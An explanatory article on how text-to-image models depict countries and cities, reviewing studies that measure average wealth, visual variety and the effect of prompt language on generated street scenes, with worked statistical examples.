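# Geographic stereotypes in AI-generated street scenes

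## How image models picture a place, and how variety can be lost

A text-to-image model produces images from written descriptions, having learned from many captioned images. When a description names a country or city, the images tend to vary little. The model may show a whole continent as poor, a whole country as one kind of downtown, or a city as its best-known landmark. A geographic stereotype is a recurring picture of a place that relies on a few features and omits much of what the place contains.

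In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026) asked two open models from 2024, FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for photorealistic street-view photos, changing only the location in the prompt. For "Juneau", the small capital of Alaska, both models produced plausible pictures of a town. For "USA", they produced dense metropolitan streets that look little like Juneau. Both models can therefore depict a small Alaskan city, but they did not produce one when the prompt named only the country.

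### From captions to pictures

Image models are trained on images and their captions. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stability AI prepared this material for Stable Diffusion 3. The company filtered out sexual content, duplicates and images that an automatic rating system scored as unattractive. Captions written by people tend to name the main subject and omit the background, which is most of the picture in a street scene. So the team used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image in words, to write new captions, and trained on a half-and-half mix of these and the originals.

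During training, a program blends an image with random noise and gives the blend and the image's caption to a neural network. The network estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the estimate and the noise it added. In the version that Esser and colleagues use, the blend is z = (1 − t)x + tε, where x is the image, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. To save computation, the network works on a compressed copy of each image, a method that goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind the Stable Diffusion family. The network learns what a place looks like from these captioned images. If the captions that contain "Juneau" mostly accompany pictures of low buildings under steep green slopes, the network makes smaller errors when it predicts those features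 for that word, so training makes it more likely to predict them.

To make a new picture, the model runs the process in reverse. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on the same family of models, describes the sequence: a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, the program generates a field of pure noise, the network removes some of the noise at each of a series of steps, and a decoder converts the result into pixels. In the Juneau experiment, FLUX.1-schnell took 4 steps and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large took 28.

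The words of the prompt affect every step. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) traced this in a model called Imagen by drawing a map for each word, showing which parts of the picture the network links to it. In *A-STAR*, the maps for "cat" and "bird" mark the cat and the bird. A place name has no single matching object, so it presumably affects all the features that accompanied it in training, such as roofs, paving, trees, signs and the width of the road.

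When the prompt and settings are fixed, only the starting noise changes between runs, so two runs of one prompt give different streets and researchers can treat the results statistically. Beneduce and colleagues regard each picture as one draw from the range of scenes the model associates with a place name, and they made 150 draws per prompt. An image set is all the images that one model produces from one prompt.

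Margins of error then work as they do in opinion polls. If half of 150 images show a downtown, the model's true rate lies within about 8 percentage points of one half, at 95 percent confidence. With 30 images, the margin widens to 18 points. If no village street appears in 150 runs, the model very probably produces one less than 2 percent of the time. These estimates apply only to the settings used. Beneduce and colleagues kept the defaults, and a user who changes them will get a somewhat different range of images.

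Esser and colleagues describe the aim of image models as producing new images that follow the distribution of the training data. That data consists of captioned pictures, and people do not photograph and caption streets in proportion to how common each kind is. A model that matched that distribution perfectly could therefore still give a lopsided view of a country, even without the other causes of narrowing.

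### Prompt scale and embeddings

The prompt scale is the level at which a prompt names a place, whether country, state, city, neighbourhood or street. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) varied this scale for 112 named streets in 25 cities. One version of each prompt gave only the city and country, another added the street and neighbourhood, and a third added the latitude and longitude as text.

How much a set of images should vary depends on the size of the place named in the prompt. Images of one short street should look alike except for camera position and light, while images of a country should differ from one another unless the country is very uniform. Readers therefore can't judge whether a set is too similar without knowing what place the prompt named.

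To compare thousands of pictures, most researchers first turn them into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a vision model assigns to an image, so that similar images get similar lists. Beneduce and colleagues and Tan both use DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without geographic labels. Its embeddings reflect objects, layout, texture, vegetation and the form of roads and buildings. Each image becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a set of images becomes a cloud of points. The centre of the cloud (the mean of the embeddings) represents the typical scene, and its spread (the covariance of the embeddings) represents how much the scenes differ. Two places can have the same centre but very different spreads. Distance in this space measures only visual resemblance, so a convincing picture of the wrong town can be very close to a picture of the right one.

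### Three different faults

The complaint that a model stereotypes a place can mean several things. A misplaced average means that the typical scene in an image set is poorer, richer, older or newer than the real place's typical scene. Too little within-place variety means that the images of a place differ from one another less than its real scenes do. Loss at the broader scale means that a model can draw the parts of a country when the prompt names them, but leaves them out when the prompt names only the country.

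Each of these errors can occur without the others. In an invented country, half the streets are on the coast and half are in the highlands. In each half, a third of the streets score 3 on a wealth scale from 1 to 5, a third score 4 and a third score 5, so the average is 4. Three imaginary models draw the country's streets, and each makes only one of the errors.

| | Wealth scores, country prompt | Average | Landscape, country prompt | Landscape, "highlands" prompt |
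|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real streets | 3, 4 and 5 in equal parts | 4 | half coast, half highland | highland |
| Model with a misplaced average | 1, 2 and 3 in equal parts | 2 | half coast, half highland | highland |
| Model with too little variety | all 4 | 4 | half coast, half highland | highland |
| Model with loss at the broader scale | 3, 4 and 5 in equal parts | 4 | all coast | highland |

Someone who scored only wealth would pass the model in the bottom row, while someone who scored landscape would say that its country set lacks variety. Both would be right, because variety is always measured in a feature the researcher has chosen. The last column distinguishes this fault from a lack of ability, since the model does draw the highlands when a prompt names them. If a model drew the coast even for "highlands", rewording the country prompt to mention them would not help.

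*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests this difference using everyday objects instead of places. One score measures how evenly a model varies an object's features when the prompt leaves them open, and the other measures whether the model can produce a feature on request. Prompts that mention only an airplane produce passenger jets and hardly any military aircraft, yet the models do produce military aircraft when the prompt asks for them. Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the much larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the score for features on request rose from 0.299 to 0.374, while the score for variety by default fell slightly, from 0.815 to 0.799. The gain in ability did not carry over into the default pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large also shows the opposite failure, often producing birds with closed wings unprompted but having trouble producing them when the prompt specifies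 closed wings.

Real image sets can also lack variety whether they look rich or poor on average. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined pictures that four models made of houses, cars and other common things in 16 countries. India was among the countries that looked poorest and Japan among those that looked richest, and the pictures of these two varied least in wealth and upkeep. Making the Indian pictures richer would correct the average but could leave the variety just as low.

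### The effective number of types

Counting types can overstate how varied a set of images is. Suppose a researcher sorts 100 generated streets into downtown, suburb and village, and counts 90, 5 and 5. The set contains three types, but a viewer who looked at a handful of the pictures would probably see only downtowns. The effective number of types corrects for this. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) defines it as the number of types in an imaginary collection that has the same diversity but in which all types are equally common. Ecologists use it to compare communities of species and call it the Hill number.

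The calculation starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain one is about the type of the next picture:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of type i and ln is the natural logarithm. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy, e^H. For the 100 streets, the downtowns contribute 0.90 × 0.105 = 0.095 to the entropy, and the suburbs and villages contribute 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.150 each. The total is 0.394, and e^0.394 is 1.48, so the set is about as varied as one with one and a half equally common types. An even split among the three types gives H = ln 3 = 1.099 and an effective number of exactly 3.

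This measure belongs to a family described in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026). A setting called the order, q, controls how much weight common types get. Order 0 counts the types and gives 3 for the streets above. Order 1 is the exponential of entropy. Order 2 puts more weight on common types and gives 1.2. Liu and colleagues compare two forests of 1,000 trees each. A forest with ten species of 100 trees each scores 10 at every order, while one with 900 trees of one species and 100 of another scores 2 at order 0 and about 1.2 at order 2. Basu and colleagues use order 1 and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by one less than the number of possible types. On this scale, the 90-5-5 set scores 0.24.

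The effective number doesn't reflect which type is most common. A set of 90 villages, 5 suburbs and 5 downtowns also gives 1.48, so the number can't show whether a model's average is wrong. Basu and colleagues report average ratings separately for this reason. The effective number also depends on the list of types. Dividing the 90 downtowns into 45 old and 45 new raises it to 2.8 although no picture has changed, so comparisons between models or countries make sense only with the same list. A value of 1.48 is a fault only if the real streets are more varied than that.

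### What each kind of study can detect

Sorting pictures by type shows what share of them belongs to each type. Ye (2023), in *Generative AI May Prefer to Present National-level Characteristics of Cities*, trained one image classifier to separate developed from underdeveloped cityscapes and another to separate traditional from modern ones, then ran both on 100 pictures for each of 25 countries. This shows how developed and how modern a country's typical scene looks and gives a rough idea of how much its scenes vary, but it doesn't record any other differences. Ye trained the classifiers on pictures from the same generator, Baidu's Wenxin Yige, so "developed" means whatever that generator draws for the word.

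Machine rating covers more features. A vision-language model scores each picture for wealth or answers questions about its roads and roofs, and the researcher can then calculate an average and an effective number for each feature. One weakness is the rater's accuracy. In the test by Basu and colleagues, the machine's wealth scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with those of people from the countries concerned, which is good but leaves room for error. Another weakness is the standard for variety. Their variety score reaches its maximum when every answer is equally common, which would be true of few real countries.

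Measuring the distance between two sets of images does not require a list of types. Beneduce and colleagues combine the gap between the sets' centres and the mismatch between their spreads in a single figure. They can compare the pictures for "USA" with those for every state and state capital, so their method is better suited than any other here to measuring loss of variety at the broader scale. But the figure does not show whether a difference comes from the centres or the spreads, and two generated sets can be very similar while both misrepresent the place.

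Reference photographs of the real place provide that missing check. Tan uses at least 25 for each street, taken from Mapillary, a collection of street-level photographs. They can show that a model's typical scene is wrong for the location. They are less useful here for checking variety, because each model made only four pictures per prompt and Tan's main score compares the average embedding of each set, so four near-copies can score well. A separate score penalises a set that varies less than the photographs do.

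Unlike embeddings, people can judge pictures against a place they know, but their judgments depend on who they are. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that raters from outside a region tend to accept stereotypes as representative more often than residents do. A survey of outsiders may therefore give high scores to pictures that residents would reject.

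Tests of commercial products show what customers receive, including the effects of hidden changes to the prompt. Liu and colleagues requested an image of Vienna 30 times from each of several OpenAI systems. In some of these systems, a language model rewrites the request before the image model receives it. Outsiders cannot inspect such a system to find where variety was lost, although Liu and colleagues could at least compare the rewritten prompts with the pictures. Thirty runs are also too few to capture rarer results reliably. A landmark that appears in one picture out of twenty has about a one in five chance of not appearing in any of the 30. Products also change quickly. The newest model in the Vienna test dates from December 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a later one and reported that people were using the company's image tools to make 4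 billion pictures a week.

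## Twenty-five countries' streets sorted by wealth and modernity

In October 2023, Ye published an early version of the claim that image models depict cities by continent. On this view, a model gives every country in a region roughly the same wealth and mix of old and new buildings, then adds a few national features. Ye's evidence came from Wenxin Yige, an image-generation platform that the Chinese search company Baidu opened in 2022 and that takes prompts in ordinary Chinese.

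### From four descriptions to 25 countries

Ye first looked at what Wenxin Yige draws for words such as "developed". The platform produced 500 street views each for "economically underdeveloped cities", "economically developed cities", "traditional cities" and "modern cities", with no country named. The underdeveloped streets usually had old, run-down buildings and some disorder, while the developed ones were neat. Traditional streets were mostly narrow and cobbled, with low buildings and an occasional lantern. Modern ones often had high-rise flats or offices.

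Ye then trained two copies of ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, on these pictures. One learned to separate underdeveloped from developed streets, and the other traditional from modern ones. Each network used 700 pictures for training, 200 for checking progress and 100 for a final test, in which the first labelled 93 correctly and the second 97.

Next, Ye requested 100 street views of cities in each of 25 countries, without naming any city, and ran both classifiers on all 2,500 pictures.

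| Countries | Pictures labelled "developed" | Pictures labelled "modern" |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries in North America and Oceania | over 80% | a large share |
| Developed countries in Europe | over 80% | a minority |
| China and Japan | 75–80% | 30–40% |
| Latin America | 50–75% | mostly a minority |
| Other countries in Asia and Africa | under 50% | under 50% |

Ye concluded that these results may reflect stereotypes in the model and gave some real counterexamples. The United States has historic cities in New England and declining ones in the Rust Belt, the old industrial region of the Midwest. Fourteen of the 20 countries with the most skyscrapers are developing countries, including China, India, Thailand and Mexico, which were all in the experiment.

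These examples show that a country can have streets of both kinds, but not how many of each a fair set would contain. A set in which 85% of American streets look developed can still include streets in the Rust Belt. Skyscraper counts favour countries with large populations, and the towers stand in a few districts of a few cities, so India can rank high and still have high-rises on far fewer than half of its streets. A "modern" share below 50% might therefore be too low, about right or even too high.

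### Correcting for the classifier's errors

The first classifier labelled 7 of the 50 underdeveloped test scenes "developed" and got all 50 developed scenes right. It therefore tends to overstate the developed share, most of all for countries whose pictures look poorest, because they have the most underdeveloped scenes to mislabel.

If o is the observed share of "developed" labels and d is the share that an error-free classifier would find, then

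o = d + 0.14(1 − d), so d = (o − 0.14) / 0.86

After correction, an observed 45% becomes about 36% (0.31 / 0.86), 80% becomes 77%, and 20% becomes 7%. The correction widens the gap between the countries that look rich and those that look poor, so the classifier's errors cannot have created it.

Chance adds more uncertainty. With 100 pictures and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The correction divides by 0.86, which widens the margin to about 11 points. The 14% error rate comes from only 50 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. With both sources of error, the corrected 36% could be anywhere from 23% to 49%.

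When two countries' observed shares are near 50%, they must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At the upper end, the gap must be about 12 points, so Ye's data cannot show a real difference between Japan, at 75–80%, and a European country at 83%. The gap between either of them and a country at 45% is far too large to attribute to chance.

The correction also assumes that the classifiers make errors at the same rates on the country pictures as they did on the test scenes. The test prompts explicitly asked for developed or underdeveloped cities, so those scenes were probably easier to classify than an ordinary street in a middle-income country. The second classifier's only errors were labelling 3 of 50 modern scenes "traditional". If the same error rate applies to the country pictures, an observed modern share of 35% should be corrected to about 37%.

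### A yardstick made from the model's own pictures

Ye compared Wenxin Yige's pictures with others it had generated, reasoning that generated pictures may not match reality, so real photographs would be a poor guide to what the model associates with a word. This method can show that a model links certain countries with certain adjectives, but without reference photographs it cannot show whether the model's typical scene of a country is poorer or older than the real streets.

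The classifiers also had to choose between only two labels. If "traditional" means cobbles and low buildings and "modern" means high-rises, a recent suburb of detached houses fits neither. European streets may be labelled traditional partly because they have cobbles. A low-rise concrete district in an African city could get the same label even if everything in it is new.

Ye also examined how confident the classifiers were about each picture. In most countries the confidence values fell within a narrow range, which Ye took as a sign that the pictures cover only a small part of the country's real variety. However, confidence measures how clearly a picture belongs to one of two categories, so Manhattan and a tidy suburb might both score 99% developed and have almost nothing else in common. Training also tends to push a network's confidence towards 0 or 100%, which gives different scenes similar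 scores. If a country's pictures split 60–40 between the two labels, a narrow range of values would have to include the dividing line, and the classifier would be unsure about most of the pictures.

### How to test the continental claim

Ye identified the continental groups by eye, from a plot with one classifier's results on each axis. People who already know the continents will easily find them in such a plot, so a calculation would be more convincing. Statisticians can split the total variation among the pictures into differences between continents, between countries on the same continent, and between pictures of the same country. If the countries do group by continent, the differences between continents should be much larger than those between countries on the same continent.

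The table below shows this for four invented countries with 100 pictures each. Both rows have the same four "developed" shares, but the countries are on different continents.

| | Continent A | Continent B | Variation between continents | Between countries on a continent | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores follow continents | 90%, 86% | 44%, 40% | 23% | under 1% | 77% |
| Scores ignore continents | 90%, 40% | 86%, 44% | 0% | 23% | 77% |

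With a yes-or-no label, the variation within a country equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of its images labelled "yes", so the large figure in the last column does not show that the pictures are varied. A set with the same mansion 50 times and the same shack 50 times would have the maximum variation. Measuring variety within a country requires either embeddings or a graded score, such as the affluence ratings collected in later studies.

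With only 25 countries, some grouping will appear by chance. A researcher can check this by shuffling the continent labels among the countries several thousand times and counting how often the shuffled labels produce groups as distinct as the real ones.

National income could also explain much of the pattern. Rich countries cluster on certain continents, so a model that used only income would produce continental groups too. But Ye's results give some evidence that income isn't the whole explanation. In 2023 the World Bank placed China, Mexico and Thailand in the same upper-middle-income group, yet China's developed share was 75–80%, Latin American countries' shares were 50–75%, and Thailand's was under 50%. Ye's groups match regions better than continents, since Asia splits in two and Mexico is grouped with Latin America instead of with the United States.

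Real streets also differ by region, so a test of the stereotype claim would have to compare the generated pictures with photographs. The claim holds only if region explains more of the variation among the generated pictures than among the photographs.

*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) is fairly close to this kind of analysis. It compared pictures of Western and Eastern countries from three commercial generators, Midjourney, GPT-Image-1 and NanoBanana. Its statistical model accounts for differences between individual countries, so many pictures of one country don't count as evidence about many countries. All three generators gave Western countries more political symbols and Eastern countries more cultural ones. The gap averaged 1.54 standard deviations for Midjourney and 1.08 for GPT-Image-1, both very large. Still, comparing two groups chosen in advance can't show whether the pictures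 differ by continent, by smaller region or by something else.

Another possible test builds on *Crossroads of Continents* (2024), which had OpenAI's DALL-E 3 draw typical scenes by country and asked other models to identify each picture's United Nations subregion. Researchers could also ask for the country. If raters got the subregion right but mixed up the countries within it, the pictures would contain regional information but little national information.

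### Chinese generators since 2023

Baidu has since put image tools into other products. In October 2025, the news site 环球网 (2025) reported that Baidu had upgraded image generation in its Wenxin Assistant, and the company page that carries Baidu's *Qianfan-VL* also lists a demonstration of an image model called ERNIE-Image. In June 2026, Baidu stopped taking questions on the website of its chatbot, Wenxin Yiyan, and directed users to a new site, according to IT之家's *文心一言官网提问入口今日关闭* (2026). That report does not mention Wenxin Yige. Ye named the platform but not the model version, so even if the platform still runs, researchers could not be sure they were repeating the experiment on the same model.

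A Chinese platform's images may also reflect views of the world from outside China. *ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* (2022), a paper on a Baidu image model from the same period, describes training data that mixed Chinese captions with English captions translated into Chinese. It also warns that the results may contain social and cultural bias from the websites that supplied the data. A model trained this way could respond to a Chinese prompt with streets like those that English speakers photographed and captioned.

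Developers of newer Chinese generators have tested how well their models depict China. ByteDance wrote 350 prompts about Chinese clothing, food, art, architecture and customs to test its Chinese-English model, *Seedream 2.0* (2025), and had professional designers score the pictures. A model scores better if, for instance, it depicts the Tang and Ming dynasties differently. The test does not measure the range of streets that the model draws when a prompt names only a country, so it can't confirm or refute Ye's finding.

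### The language of the prompt

Ye wrote all the prompts in Chinese, so language cannot explain why Thailand's pictures differ from those of the United States, but the choice of Chinese could have shifted every country's pictures in the same direction. *Text to Image Generation* (2022) tested the same simple prompts in four languages on two early image models, DALL-E 2 and the smaller Craiyon, and found that performance varied significantly between languages, with some Spanish prompts losing part of their meaning.

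Language can also change which place a model draws. Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a photo of" followed by the word for "city" in Arabic, Chinese, German, English, Russian or Spanish. The prompt named no country, but the model drew a different city for each language. In a larger experiment with six models and 200 concepts, pictures for Hindi, Arabic and Greek tended to look older, and those for Russian and English more modern. Modernity is also one of the two scales that Ye measured. The averages include prompts that named a nationality in English, so the difference is not due to language alone. A vision-language model rated the pictures, and it agreed with people on whether a picture looked modern or ancient for 75% of those that both rated.

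Ventura and colleagues added just one Arabic, Russian or German letter to the prompt "a photo of a king" and got kings with features of the matching culture. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) measured cultural shifts similarly, by inserting characters from other scripts into prompts such as "A small town" and "People walk through the streets of a city".

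When a prompt's language suggests one country and its words name another, both can influence the picture. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) measured which had the stronger influence, using prompts for people of 171 cultural identities, in 14 languages, on seven open models. Each picture's score is its similarity to the average picture of the named culture minus its similarity to the average picture from prompts in the same language. Suppose a Finnish prompt asks for a German person, and the result has a similarity of 0.62 to the average German picture and 0.66 to the average picture from Finnish prompts. The score is −0.04, so the language had the stronger influence.

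Six of the seven models had negative average scores, and Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest at −0.048. Some of the effects appeared in the background. More than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures from Finnish prompts contained trees, often in snowy forests, and over 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had arid, sandy or bushy surroundings. When Holtermann and colleagues repeated the test with houses in seven languages, the scores correlated closely with those for people (0.876), so the effect probably extends to streets.

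Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, reported what looks like the opposite problem. Prompts in languages other than English often gave culturally neutral or English-looking pictures, including of buildings. Adding an explicit description, such as "Italian" before "architecture", made the culture much easier to recognise. In one model, PEA-Diffusion, they also found a small group of units that respond to cultural words. With explicit descriptions, vision-language models identified the culture in 36% of its pictures. Switching those units off cut this to 8%, while switching off the same number at random left it at 33%. The model had learned what the cultures look like, but a plain noun was not enough to make them appear in its pictures.

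The two findings are consistent, given how the models process text. Both teams tested AltDiffusion, whose text encoder was trained to give a word and its translations similar numbers. The Arabic word for "city" therefore produces a picture much like the English default. When Ventura and colleagues gave AltDiffusion translated words, every picture they matched to the wrong culture looked American or German. Encoders without this training represent different scripts less similarly, and an unfamiliar script mainly produces pictures of the places where people use it. AltDiffusion was also the only model with a positive average in the test by Holtermann and colleagues. Its pictures followed the language more for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not explicitly trained it on.

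In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the prompt first, so the prompt's original language never reaches the image model. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent prompts in 15 languages to three of these systems. DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 turned every prompt into English, while GPT-Image-1.5 left about half in other languages.

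The latest evidence suggests that the country named in a prompt now affects the images more than the prompt's language does. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) tested six current systems, including the Chinese model HiDream-O1, on 960 social situations such as a teacher talking with students. It scored each system from −1 to 1 on six pairs of opposing values, such as hierarchy and equality, based on how many of its pictures supported each side. Switching from English to Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09 on average. Changing the named country from the United States to China raised the score for hierarchy by 0.31 in English prompts and 0.28 in Chinese ones. In one example, Google's Nano Banana 2 added a bowing guest and an older host in a Zhongshan suit, a style of jacket from the early 20th century. These scenes show people and manners, so the result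 may not hold for streets. Researchers could test this by giving one generator Ye's 25 countries in Chinese and then in English, and scoring both sets of images with the same classifier.

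## Machine ratings of wealth, upkeep and variety in 16 countries

Ye's classifiers gave each street one of two labels. GeoDiv, which Basu and colleagues published in February 2026, instead uses five-point scales and a long list of specific questions. It can therefore show how rich a country looks in the pictures and what those pictures have in common.

The team tested four open models: Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) and FLUX.1-dev (2024). Prompts of the form "a photo of a car in Nigeria" covered 16 countries and ten subjects: backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves. Each model made 250 pictures for each combination of country and subject, which gives 40,000 per model and 160,000 in all.

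None of these prompts specifies a street. Streets appear mainly as background, behind cars, houses and shopfronts. The models also differ in which objects they place outdoors. FLUX.1 put 84% of its chairs indoors, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 put 1% there.

### From pictures to scores

For each subject, five language models generated questions with lists of possible answers, and a sixth merged the results. The questions about houses cover the main building material, roof shape and whether the ground outside is grass, paving or dirt. The background questions are the same for every subject. For outdoor scenes, they cover road type, building density, how busy the area looks and which natural features are visible.

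Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, then answered the questions for each picture. A preliminary check removed pictures in which the feature was not visible. The model could choose several answers or "none of the above", an option it used in only 2.6% of cases. It also rated every picture from 1 to 5 for affluence, which describes the whole scene and runs from impoverished to luxury, and for maintenance, which describes the condition of the main object. A Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground scored 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, while a dusty luxury car in Egypt scored 5 and 2.

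Basu and colleagues turned the answers to each question into a variety score, which is the effective number rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

variety score = (effective number − 1) / (number of possible answers − 1)

The set of 90 downtowns, 5 suburbs and 5 villages scores 0.24 with three possible answers. With three more possible answers that never appeared, the same pictures would score about 0.10, so scores are hard to compare between questions with different numbers of answers. The affluence and maintenance scales both have five levels, so a score of 0.35 on either is equivalent to about 2.4 equally common levels (1 + 0.35 × 4).

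### Which countries look rich, and in which model

India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, averaging 3.53 and 4.30. The affluence gap is 1.22 points.

The gap between models is even larger. Across all countries, FLUX.1's pictures averaged 3.82 for affluence and Stable Diffusion 2.1's averaged 2.41. The houses that three of the models drew for Nigeria show how much depends on the choice of model:

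| Houses in Nigeria | Affluence | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2.18 | 3.81 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.15 | 4.99 |

For Nigeria, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew run-down rural houses, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew well-kept ones on bare earth. FLUX.1 drew large houses with porches and lawns, much like those it drew for India, the UK and the US. Its maintenance ratings averaged 4.73 across all subjects and countries, with a variety score of only 0.15, equivalent to about 1.6 equally common rating levels. FLUX.1 mostly avoids depicting Nigeria as poor, but its depiction is equally narrow and resembles a wealthy Western suburb.

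### Roads, walls and lawns

The answers about backgrounds come closest to describing streets. Across the models, 77% of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road behind them, and 85% of cars in the US had a paved one. FLUX.1 tended to put cars in Nigeria and Egypt on unpaved surfaces, though it otherwise nearly always drew paved ones. Dense buildings appeared in 57% of pictures for India and 17% of those for the UAE. In every country, most backgrounds were quiet and nearly empty of people. Mountains or hills appeared in 12% of pictures on average, ranging from 1.1% for Nigeria to 24% for Turkey.

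Houses varied even less on some questions. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British ones were brick. With six possible materials, the Egyptian set has a variety score of about 0.01. The Stable Diffusion models generally showed grass around US houses and dirt, gravel or paving around those in Egypt, Nigeria and India, whereas FLUX.1 showed lawns in Nigeria and India too.

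A lopsided percentage can reflect real conditions, since many Nigerian roads are unpaved and most British houses are brick. The Egyptian figure is harder to defend because the country's modern housing is mostly concrete and brick. Judging the other percentages requires photographs of real streets.

### Comparison with real photographs

Basu and colleagues ran the same questions and ratings on GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects that people in many countries contributed.

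| Variety score | Generated pictures, average of four models | GeoDE photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the main object | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Background | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Maintenance | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The photographs varied much more than the generated pictures in maintenance, or how worn things look. Their variety was equivalent to about 3.4 equally common levels on the scale, compared with about 2.4 for the generated pictures. The exception was affluence, or how rich the scenes look, where the photographs varied only slightly more than the generated pictures, whose score was about 0.35 for every model.

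*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) supports the general finding with a different method. It also used 250 generated pictures for each object and country, and measured their precision and recall against real pictures. Precision is the share of generated pictures that look like real ones, and recall is the share of the real range that the generated pictures cover. The generated pictures looked realistic but were repetitive and missed much of the real range.

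GeoDE is an imperfect basis for comparison in these 16 countries. Basu and colleagues used no photographs from India or the United States, two of the countries whose pictures they discuss most. Some of the other sets are small, with 12 houses from China compared with 307 from Nigeria. Small sets tend to understate variety because they often miss rare answers, so the true gap between photographs and generated pictures may be larger than the table suggests. In GeoDE, 96% of the cooking pots are indoors, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 put 99% of its pots outdoors, so the background scores partly compare indoor settings with outdoor ones.

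The photographs also show that a higher variety score doesn't always mean more realistic pictures. For cars in Indonesia, the GeoDE photographs score 0.49 for variety in the car's appearance, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 0.85. The photographs mostly show ordinary mid-range cars in towns, while the model's pictures include many old, rusty or damaged vehicles and average only 1.9 for affluence. FLUX.1 scores 0.54, close to the photographs, even though its cars are mostly expensive SUVs and saloons in smart suburbs.

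### Do richer countries get less varied pictures?

Basu and colleagues found that images of richer countries tended to be slightly less varied. Each country's average across the four variety scores had a correlation of −0.27 with total GDP and −0.28 with GDP per person. Background variety followed the same pattern, with scores of 0.37 for Indonesia and 0.36 for Nigeria, compared with 0.27 for the UK and Spain and 0.25 for Italy.

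A correlation of −0.28 across only 16 countries is weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.25, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or mildly positive. The result still counts against the assumption that richer countries get much more varied pictures.

The country ranking may also contain an error. The 16 country scores average 0.387 and the four models' scores average 0.363, although both averages should describe the same pictures. The difference is almost exactly what would result if the country scores included the GeoDE photographs. Including them would raise a country's score by about 0.03, except in India and the United States, which have no GeoDE photographs. If the photographs vary about equally in every country, removing them would move the United States from 13th place to about 7th and India from last to third from last, leaving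 Japan and the UK with the least varied pictures. Because the United States is the richest country in the group, the link with income would probably weaken further.

The prompt's wording adds further uncertainty, at least for FLUX.1. When the team changed "a photo of a house in Egypt" to "a house located in Egypt", and did the same for other subjects and countries, FLUX.1's new variety scores had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the original ones, compared with 0.80 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. FLUX.1's pictures changed most in the backgrounds, where the streets are. For example, "located" produced more courtyards and tiled surfaces behind chairs.

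### Newer models and variety

Averaged over all four scores, the oldest model produced the most varied pictures:

| Model | Object | Background | Average of all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

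This agrees with the slight decline that Teotia and colleagues found between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. But only one of the four models predates 2024, so the trend depends heavily on that model.

The size of the decline also depends on the score used. About three quarters of the difference between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1 comes from the maintenance score, since FLUX.1 draws nearly everything in perfect condition. Its backgrounds are slightly more varied than those of the other two 2024 models. For streets, therefore, the decline since 2022 is real but fairly small.

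Some of the older model's variety may come from poor drawing. Basu and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced distorted stoves with no recognisable cooktop. A rater could easily score a badly drawn stove as a badly damaged one, which would make the maintenance scores more varied without making the pictures more like real kitchens.

### Can the rater recognise the country?

All these scores come from a vision-language model that learned from large collections of captioned images, much as image generators do. If it associates Nigeria with poverty, it may rate a Nigerian street lower than an identical street elsewhere. Some of the apparent bias in the pictures would then come from the rating model.

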